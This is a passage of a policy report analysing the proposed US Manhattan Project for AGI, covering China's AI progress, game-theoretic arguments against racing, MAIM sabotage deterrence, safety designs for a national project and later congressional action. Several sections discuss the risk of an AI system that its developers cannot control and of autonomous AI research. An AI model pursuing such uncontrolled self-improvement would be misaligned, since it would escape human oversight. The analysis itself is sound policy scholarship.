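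A company can use distillation to stay a few months behind the leader at low cost, but it needs a leader to copy. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the less likely China is to reach AGI first, and the sooner it could follow if an American company got there. The House chairmen came close to describing this situation in their foreword when they wrote that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used stolen intelligence to close the gap.

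Chips remained China's main weakness. Chinese-made AI chips took nearly 41 percent of the country's market in 2025, where Nvidia once held 90 percent or more. For 2026, Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest chips and Cambricon 500,000. These are much less capable than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in quantity without modern lithography machines. Chan expects the export controls to slow China for now but speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

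Chinese companies also got American chips despite the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from early December, put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just told Congress that the company broke no trade laws. Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips, which the Commission had worried about in 2024. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely. The six-month gap could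 therefore widen in 2027.

China's advantage is in electricity, the main constraint on new data centers in the United States. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects it to add almost six times as much as the United States over the next five years. If Chinese companies solved their chip problem, they would have little trouble powering the chips.

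### Who uses the word "race"

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, found little evidence that China was in a race to superintelligence. It argued that talk of such a race was dangerous because it could help bring one about. An essay in The Wire China described how executives at American companies have invoked a Chinese AGI threat to ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation of AI, and access to copyrighted data.

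Edelman, a former White House official, told the Brookings podcast that in Washington the race was more a justification for policies than the reason for them. He thought competition was more deeply built into policy in China, where leaders had political and economic reasons to think in terms of a race. Chorzempa found military metaphors in China's five-year plan, which also called for winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Chinese leaders believe they are competing with the United States in AI, but they have mostly defined the contest as one over factories, chips and markets, where being first to AGI would not settle the outcome.

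Even the first country to build AGI might not gain much from it. The Center for a New American Security is a think tank that generally supports a strong American defense. Its framework, *Superpowers and AGI*, describes how the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI develops. It doesn't share the assumption in Helberg's phrase that the first country to build AGI would gain power, because a country can lose influence from a technology it built first.

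The history of China's chip program gives some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry. Chinese governments had wanted their own semiconductor industry for decades, but Chan credits American restrictions with pushing the effort "into high gear". Those restrictions took away something Chinese companies needed, which a declared American race to AGI would not do by itself. But Chinese leaders who are still only exploring AGI would have to decide how to respond if the United States announced that it meant to build it first.

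## How AI safety researchers answered

Researchers who study how advanced AI could cause catastrophes began to answer the Commission within weeks. Most of them took AGI more seriously than the Commission had in its chapter on AI. They accepted that AGI might arrive soon and upset the balance of power, and argued that this was a reason for the United States not to race.

### The case for a race, turned around

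Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite the AGI recommendation as a sign that the idea of a race was gaining influence in American politics. They identify two assumptions behind it. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either, and find three dangers.

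The first is war. If an American program could end with the power to disarm China, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop it before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers. The United States could avoid this danger if China failed to see what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no rival to race. It could try to hide the program, but the electricity use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Good security could keep Chinese spies from stealing the system and erasing the American lead, but it would also make an attack look more attractive.

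The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage implies that it is more likely and would be worse. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its developers' survival if they could not control it. To stay ahead of rival AI systems as well as armies, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own AI research. Its developers would then have little time to develop new ways to control it.

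The third danger is to democracy. A system that gave the United States power over other countries would also give whoever ran it power over other Americans, whether that was a company, a project leader or a group of security officials, and would make a coup much easier. The United States could win the race and still end up with the authoritarian superintelligence that supporters of the race want to prevent.

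This is a good answer to Michael Kuiken, who defended the recommendation by saying that the United States would be at a perpetual disadvantage if China got to AGI first. Anyone who believes that should expect Chinese leaders to fear the United States getting there first. It is a weaker answer to someone who wants AGI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman concede that a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. Their argument therefore applies if the Commission's definition is read strictly, so that AGI must surpass the best people at every task. It applies much less to a program that buys human-level systems from several companies.

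Their argument also makes war seem more certain than it is. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first bomb test in 1964 and decided against it. Governments often tolerate a frightening weapons program because a war would be worse. But even a small chance of war between nuclear powers is a serious danger, and the Commission did not mention it.

### How much trust restraint needs

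A supporter of racing could accept all three dangers and still say that the United States has to race. This is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with the payoffs below for the United States, where higher numbers are better. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

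| Payoff to the United States | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

If both countries hold back, neither wants to start racing alone, because its payoff would fall from 10 to 2. If both race, neither wants to stop alone, because its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

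An American president would not know which column applied. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. At even odds, restraint is worth 5 and racing 1.5. At 10 percent, restraint is worth 1 and racing 1.1, so a president this worried about China would have a slight reason to race.

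Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make restraint sensible. But that conclusion depends heavily on the zero in the table, which makes being left behind only one point worse than a race between both countries. Elsewhere they write that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. Different numbers give very different answers:

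| Payoffs | Chance of Chinese restraint needed |
|---|---|
| As in the table above | 11% |
| Being left behind is worth −20 | 72% |
| Being left behind is worth −20, and racing alone is worth 8 | 91% |
| Being left behind is worth −20, and racing alone is worth 12 | No chance is high enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone now beats mutual restraint. Rows near the bottom of the table match the views of someone who thinks the United States could win safely and that losing would be a disaster, and who will therefore want to race.

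The dangers of a race have the opposite effect. Suppose being left behind is worth −20 and racing alone is worth 2, but a race between both countries is worth −15 because it would probably end in war or loss of control. The chance needed then falls from 72 percent to 38 percent. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether losing to China would be far worse than a race that both countries might lose.

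Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a cautious government would race. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it would choose the 10 percent risk, though it would be risking everyone else's survival too. If inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent, the government would hold back.

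In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning the race is worth less than its supporters assume. They doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate another. If AI improves in steps, dominance might require a country to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and the rival could prevent such a gap by stealing or copying the leader's models. In their revised payoffs, a country gets 3 if it races alone or if neither country races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races.

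They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. On their numbers, racing is never worse than restraint and is better if there is any chance that the rival will race, so a government nervous about its rival would still race.

Their better argument is that a country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race, while one that holds back makes a race less likely. An American program would therefore itself lower *p* in the first table. This matters most when the rival has not decided whether to race, which fairly described China in late 2024 and still does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic.

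### Checking on a rival

Restraint is hard to sustain if neither side can check what the other is doing. Political scientists have found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell the weapon from civilian technology and the technology is not built into the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need enormous data centers, which are visible by satellite, and whistleblowers, auditors and devices built into chips could provide further evidence.

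They are probably too optimistic, because the data centers that could train a superintelligence look much like the ones that train and run commercial products. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* why nuclear inspection is a poor model. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant's operators have enriched their uranium, but at a data center they would find no physical trace to distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Katzke and Futerman also concede that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

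Chips that record or restrict their own use could help. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one estimate that engineers could build a convincing prototype in about 18 months, and another that such devices could take several years to develop and deploy. Until then, governments would have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and informers. These might provide the 11 percent confidence in the first example, but probably not the 72 percent in the second.

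### Deterrence by sabotage

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. The three expected that a country that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project. They proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to restrain rivals that do not trust each other.

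Under this system, each government spies on the other's most advanced AI projects. If one project seems likely to give its owner control over everybody else, the rival starts with covert sabotage and can escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. A government that expects this has less reason to start such a project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM the threat is to wreck the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

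They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They also want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on a series of escalating responses, allow inspections, and avoid protecting data centers so heavily that a rival sees it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

A program like the one the Commission proposed would be an obvious target. Congress would normally debate it and vote on its budget in public, and its purpose would be in its name. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centers give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

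Hendrycks and Khoja report and answer many of the problems critics have found with MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a government loses about as much by halting its own project as it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still push the government toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but it is weaker as a defense of deterrence, because a deterrent should persuade the rival not to start.

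David Abecassis, another critic, worries that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that by most projections it would take months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs. Neither side can be sure, because no company is known to have run such a process from beginning to end.

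The most serious objection is that a government with poor intelligence could attack a harmless data center, or conclude too late that a dangerous project was under way. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these risks come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack anyway. But a policy that treats attacks on data centers as a normal response would make them easier to justify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if better security ruled out spying and cyberattacks, only missiles would be left. They also note that sabotage cannot easily stop progress in algorithms, so it could delay superintelligence but not prevent it indefinitely.

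According to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM also needs security that is strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a rival government to see what is going on and interfere. Any company or government would find it hard to aim for that level, which keeps changing as AI tools for attack and defense develop.

### Seven ways for a national project to fail

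Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built in the near future would probably cause human extinction. They compared a national project with three alternatives: an international agreement to build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them, the present arrangement in which private companies develop AI with little government control, and a standoff like MAIM.

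| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, little control | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments by Barnett and Scher, who favor a halt. They still see an advantage in the national project over the present arrangement, because a government that controlled the most powerful models could keep them away from terrorists. They rate it worse on war and lock-in, and no better on loss of control.

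They list seven ways the project could fail, in roughly the order they might occur:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project provokes a war or a campaign of sabotage.
4. Chips or current methods prove inadequate.
5. The project builds a system that nobody can control.
6. The system works but gives no decisive advantage, perhaps because it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation.
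7. Somebody uses it to seize power, or the government finds that it cannot use it at all.

Barnett and Scher attach no probabilities to these failures, but a project could be likely to avoid each one and still be unlikely to avoid them all. If it had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the seven, and the chances were independent, it would avoid all of them about 48 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure is 21 percent. The chances are linked, however, so the true odds could be better than these figures. A large American lead, for example, would make it easier both to stay ahead of China and to take time over safety.

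The seven failures are also not equally bad. If current methods proved inadequate, Congress would have wasted money, but nobody would have died. The sixth is a failure only if the United States wants to dominate other countries, and the Commission never said it does. A project that produced useful, well-controlled AGI without military supremacy would have met the Commission's stated goal. But war and loss of control would be disasters on any view, and Barnett and Scher are right that haste makes both more likely.

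The Commission asked for the most general goal possible. The researchers suggest that if the government wants a strategic advantage, it might be safer to aim for a specific capability than to build superintelligence and decide later what to do with it. A narrower goal might also require less powerful AI.

### What a single project could do better

The case for a national project is better if the realistic alternative is several private companies racing one another with poor security, rather than restraint. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access inside them. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, but weaker versions are widely accepted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale,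 where level five can withstand the best-resourced states. They think companies are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months.

On this view, private competition exposes the United States to most of the dangers of a race without securing its lead. A single project could guard fewer sites, vet its staff and keep its best models from spreading. It could also set one rule for when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead. A single project would not face that pressure from American competitors. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, agree that merging other efforts into it could lengthen the American lead and reduce the time pressure. They add that the government could more easily halt one project than several companies.

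A defender of the project can also argue that if the United States cannot verify whether China has stopped, an American halt might hand the lead to a government with weaker safeguards. A secured project could keep the lead and, as Aschenbrenner argued, use part of it to work on safety. If the chance of Chinese restraint is low and inspectors cannot raise it, the project may be the least bad choice.

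But these benefits come from centralizing AI development, and the contracts that Kuiken described would leave it spread across competing companies. Such a program would lose most of the safety advantages of a national project, because it would have no single rule for stopping and no single set of guarded sites. It would still do much of the diplomatic harm, because its declared purpose would alarm China. A single project would have more of the safety advantages, but it would also concentrate power, and an enemy could disable it by hitting fewer targets.

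A lead over China might also leave little time for extra safety work. A project that was about half a year ahead could spend at most that long on it before China caught up, and less if Chinese spies stole its models. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use the lead for safety work, and the Commission's recommendation included no instruction to do so.

### Conditions for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but proposes seven features to reduce the danger if it does. These features would give people inside the project the information and authority to stop it. The proposal draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

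Any member of the technical staff could halt a model's training, much as any Toyota assembly-line worker can pull a cord to stop production. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding power over decisions such as whether to train a larger model. Before each major step, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. A large majority of the board would have to accept it. One team would audit the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

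The project would also set limits on AI systems that do AI research. If such systems made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to check the work. A national laboratory outside the project's secure core would develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that the government could change course if AGI proved too dangerous.

The feature most relevant to the Commission is an intelligence office that would track rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on false beliefs about how close Germany and the Soviet Union were to a bomb. They had accepted what they thought was a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. An AGI project could make a similar mistake if its leaders wrongly believed China was about to win. The intelligence office would therefore be separate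 from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.

This is almost the opposite of Kuiken's advice to assume China will surprise the United States and not wait for a warning. Spies do miss things, but leaders who always assume the worst will always have a reason to skip a safety test. With good intelligence, they can at least tell when they have time to run one.

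Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a project that followed these rules strictly would reach AGI later than one that did not. It would have to pause, perhaps for a long time, because nobody yet knew how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than those of 2025. The proposal is a sensible design for a cautious national project, but it is hard to combine with a race, because the board would have to stop the work just when the project's leaders were most afraid of losing.

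The board's independence would also be hard to protect. A president who believed China was weeks from AGI would put enormous pressure on the board's members, and Congress could change their powers. Still, a board created by law would be harder to ignore than a company's promise.

### An Apollo project for tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) agrees with the Commission that the government should spend heavily on AI, but disagrees about what it should fund. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, defines AGI as a system that acts on its own, can take on almost any task, and matches or exceeds the best people. He thinks the combination of these three properties makes AGI dangerous. A system with only one or two of them can still be very useful and is easier to control. For instance, a program that predicts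 protein shapes better than any chemist can't run a company or plan a war.

He therefore proposes an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI, and suggests four things it could include:

- security devices in chips, with the infrastructure to monitor the computing power behind the strongest systems
- mathematical methods to prove that an AI system has a certain property, such as a working off switch
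- a national effort to rewrite existing software so that it is provably secure
- public investment in AI for science, run by the Energy Department and the main science agencies

Matt Chessen and Craig Martell had also preferred Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model, but they wanted an open program that would keep America ahead in AGI. Aguirre wants the money spent on alternatives to AGI.

He also thinks a Manhattan Project would do little to speed up AGI, because by his estimate the people and money already devoted to advancing AI equaled a dozen Manhattan Projects in early 2025. This fits the Commission's own evidence on American computing power. But more government money would encourage China to start its own project, alarm other rivals and make an international agreement harder.

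Much of Aguirre's program would be worth having even if he is wrong about AGI. Secure software would protect the country against Chinese hackers using today's models, and chip monitoring would help enforce both export controls and any future agreement. Mathematical proof is the most speculative part. In 2025 it worked for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre calls extending it to AI itself very ambitious. AI systems have since become far better at mathematics, which should help, but engineers would still have to define "safe" precisely before a computer could prove that a system is safe.

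A larger gap in his plan is that better tools would not stop another country from building AGI. He therefore also wants legal limits on computing power and, in time, international agreements, which bring back the problem of verification. He admits that the distinction between tools and AGI is hard to maintain, because developers who greatly increase one of his three properties tend to increase the others. A very capable general assistant may need only a little extra software before it can act on its own.

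### The calls to slow down in 2026

When the Commission reported, the heads of leading AI companies sounded more supportive of a race than opposed to it. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote him as an example of the view they reject. In 2026, he and several competitors began asking for a slower pace.

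In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

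These calls weaken the claim that a race is unavoidable, at least among American companies. Executives who publicly ask for limits on every company, including their own, are describing something closer to a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would want to keep racing even if the others stopped. In a trust dilemma, companies would slow down if they could rely on their competitors to do the same, and a law could give them that assurance.

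There is reason to discount what AI company leaders say. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to serve themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford tests and inspectors more easily than small ones. In September, chatbot subscribers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The risk of such lawsuits is one reason companies may prefer a law to a private arrangement.

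Companies acting alone have taken only modest steps. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. As the trust dilemma predicts, a single company can do little if the others carry on.

The calls contain much less about China. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and no Chinese company is known to have joined the September call. The United States could probably wait 60 to 90 days and still keep part of a half-year lead. Two or three such waits in a row could use up the lead, unless Chinese companies also slowed down because they had fewer new American models to copy. To go further, Washington would need a way to check what Chinese laboratories were doing, and the employees asked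 the government to help develop the tools for that.

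## What Congress and the Commission did next

Congress does not appear to have created or funded an AGI program in the two years after the Commission recommended one, and no member seems to have introduced a bill to do so. A short provision could have escaped notice, since members introduce well over ten thousand bills in a two-year Congress and part of the budget is classified. The Army hid the original Manhattan Project from most of Congress, but a large AGI program would be hard to miss because it would require chips and data centers from companies that report their largest contracts to investors.

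The Congress that received the report had almost no time to act on it. Negotiators were already finishing the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024. The next Congress funded the rest of that fiscal year with a law that mostly continued existing spending.

On 17 December 2024, four weeks after the Commission reported, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published its own report on AI. None of its 89 recommendations called for a program to build AGI. The task force wanted Congress to regulate AI in small steps, one industry at a time, and to keep funding basic research. It had worked on the report for most of the year, mostly before the Commission published, so the omission was not a rejection of the Commission's proposal. It does suggest that the House members who had studied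 AI most closely had not reached a similar view on their own.

Congress came closest to funding the recommendation in July 2025, when the tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for use in AI and to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. The funding helped prepare for the Genesis Mission, an executive-branch program to use AI in research. Congress wanted tools for scientists and set no goal of matching people at every kind of mental work, although "self-improving" sounds like a step toward AGI. The sum was about half of one percent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

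### A committee to study AGI

Congress came closest to addressing the Commission's subject in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

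On 31 July 2025, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, had introduced a bill with the same deadline. He called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). House and Senate negotiators included the committee in the compromise bill they released that December (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). By then AGI was no longer in the committee's name, though it was still in its instructions.

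No public evidence connects the Commission to the bill. The Commission may have influenced it through Michael Kuiken, who used to work for Chuck Schumer, with whom Rounds had worked on AI policy. But a senator who followed AI in 2025 had plenty of other reasons to ask the Pentagon about AGI.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose other members are also senior officials and officers. Its first task is to write policy on how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern advanced AI and reduce its risks. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* describes the policy as covering systems "approaching artificial general intelligence". That wording lets the committee start work on systems that are plainly not yet AGI, whereas the Commission's definition would leave officials arguing over whether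 a system met it.

The members must also forecast how AI will develop. *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists AGI timelines and adversaries' progress toward AGI among the subjects they must study. Lawfare also lists an analysis of threats.

These tasks directly address two premises that the Commission relied on but did not support. The first is that enough money and computing power can produce AGI within a useful period, and the second is that China is trying to build it. A good answer on either would be better than anything in the Commission's chapter on AI. The committee has less reason to examine whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, or whether private companies are too slow. Congress could therefore receive an excellent report in January and still not know whether to fund a race to build AGI.

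The committee also has no power to start a Manhattan Project for AGI. It cannot sign contracts with AI companies, buy computing power or give anyone priority for supplies, and Congress gave it no program to run. Its members could conclude that AGI is far off, that the Pentagon should buy it from companies when it arrives, or that it would be too dangerous to build. The Commission, by contrast, had already decided that the country should build AGI and wanted Congress to fund the work.

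Congress put the committee in the part of the law that deals with cyberspace. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists that part's other subjects as cyber operations, security, information technology and reporting. These mostly concern how the Pentagon uses and protects its own systems. A committee of defense officials is not an obvious body to settle the larger question of who should develop the country's most powerful AI.

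It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. If it did, the committee will have time for at least three meetings before its report is due. That is very little time for people with other demanding jobs, so the quality of the forecasts will depend on the staff who prepare them.

The law had other AI provisions, nearly two dozen in all, according to a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold for the Institute for Law & AI. Many are meant to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, and others require it to test the models it uses in a standard way. Another provision, which Lawfare identifies as section 6601, tells the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The Commission had not asked for this guidance, which is only a start because companies can ignore it.

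### Bills to test and restrain AI

Senators who wrote bills about the most capable AI systems focused more on testing them than on building them. On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to check, before release, whether advanced models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

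In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the largest models to put them through an Energy Department testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would also advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalization among the options. The most ambitious reading of the Commission's proposal would also put the government in charge of AGI, but the Commission wanted to get the technology sooner, while Hawley and Blumenthal saw a takeover as a way to stop or control it.

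Their bill does not appear to have become law. In July 2025 the Senate had also voted 99–1 against stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, so Congress left limits on AI to the states.

More than a year later, little had changed. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role, even though the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for regulation. The paper called for some immediate measures, including independent reviewers inside the companies, and a new bipartisan commission to work out the rest. One precedent it cited was the 9/11 Commission, which reported in July 2004. Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies that December, under pressure from a national disaster and the victims' families. There was no similar pressure behind the US-China Commission's AGI proposal,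 and Congress did not take it up, even though the commissioners had agreed on it unanimously.

By early December 2026 Congress had not finished the NDAA for fiscal 2027. According to the Commission, both parties were pushing for tighter controls on chip exports. A program to build AGI does not seem to have been under discussion.

That summer, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an NDAA amendment that would make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for coordinating how the department develops AI and gets it "into operational use" (House Rules Committee, 2026). Members file hundreds of amendments to each NDAA, and many never get a vote. Harrigan's is typical of Congress, which has wanted the military to use available AI systems sooner.

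The steering committee's report is due four weeks after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the first NDAA it could influence is the one for fiscal 2028. If the AI companies' forecasts are roughly right, much of what the committee says about timelines could be out of date by then.

### What happened to the other nine

Congress and the president did more with some of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's other key recommendations. The table compares the Commission's 2024 recommendations with what followed. "None known" means that no such law has come to public attention, though a long bill may contain a smaller provision.

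| Request in 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Program to acquire AGI | Not adopted; a committee will study AGI | NDAA for fiscal 2026 |
| 2. End duty-free entry for cheap online purchases | Adopted, and extended to other goods | Executive orders; July 2025 tax and spending law |
| 3. End tax breaks for investing in blacklisted Chinese companies | Not adopted | None known |
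| 4. Stronger export controls | Partly adopted | August 2025 law on licence reports; 2026 appropriations |
| 5. Oversight of Chinese involvement in biotechnology, with more federal investment | Partly adopted, in a different form | BIOSECURE Act, in the NDAA for fiscal 2026 |
| 6. Limits on imports of Chinese humanoid robots and grid equipment | No general ban | None known |
| 7. Office to control American investment in China | Mostly adopted | Outbound investment act, in the NDAA for fiscal 2026 |
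| 8. Power to recall unsafe goods from unresponsive Chinese sellers | Not adopted | None known |
| 9. Repeal of China's permanent normal trade relations | Not adopted | Bills only |
| 10. Classified study of how well the US could detect Chinese preparations for war | Unclear | Possibly classified |

Four of the other nine recommendations led to some action, which is better than the Commission's reputation suggests. Its clearest success was the end of the de minimis exemption, which let packages worth up to $800 enter the country duty-free and with little inspection. More than a billion such packages arrived in 2024, many from Chinese online sellers such as Temu and Shein.

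President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 and for all other countries on 29 August. Congress repealed it in the July 2025 law, effective July 2027. A later president could reverse an executive order but would need Congress to undo the repeal. The Commission had asked to end the exemption only for goods sold through online marketplaces, so these changes went further than its request. It had also asked for more customs staff and technology, and inspectors will have trouble checking the extra packages without them.

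Congress followed the Commission's biotechnology recommendation much less completely. Under the BIOSECURE Act, federal agencies may not buy from certain Chinese-linked biotechnology companies, or from contractors who use those companies' equipment or services for federal work. The Commission had wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to require approval before Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States, and to monitor that involvement afterwards. An American company with no federal business could fall outside the BIOSECURE Act entirely, but would have needed permission for Chinese involvement under the Commission's plan.

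On export controls, the Commission wanted Congress to see details of sensitive licences within 30 days. An August 2025 law instead requires the Commerce Department to report once a year on licence applications involving certain Chinese and other foreign companies. These reports let Congress judge the policy as a whole, but usually long after the goods have shipped. Congress also raised the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual budget from $191 million to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, which should pay for some of the experts and agents the Commission wanted. The proposed task force, which would have reported to the national security advisor, does not seem to exist.

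Officials have more money for enforcement, but what they should enforce is still unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and firmly enforcing the limits on chips and computing power. It expects an outcome between the two and puts recursive self-improvement at the center of the debate.

Congress gave the Treasury Department a permanent legal basis for banning some American investments in China and requiring notice of others, in fields such as AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The Commission had asked for a new office. Treasury already ran a smaller program under an order President Biden signed in 2023, so the law differs from the recommendation mostly in how the work is organized.

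### Why those and not AGI?

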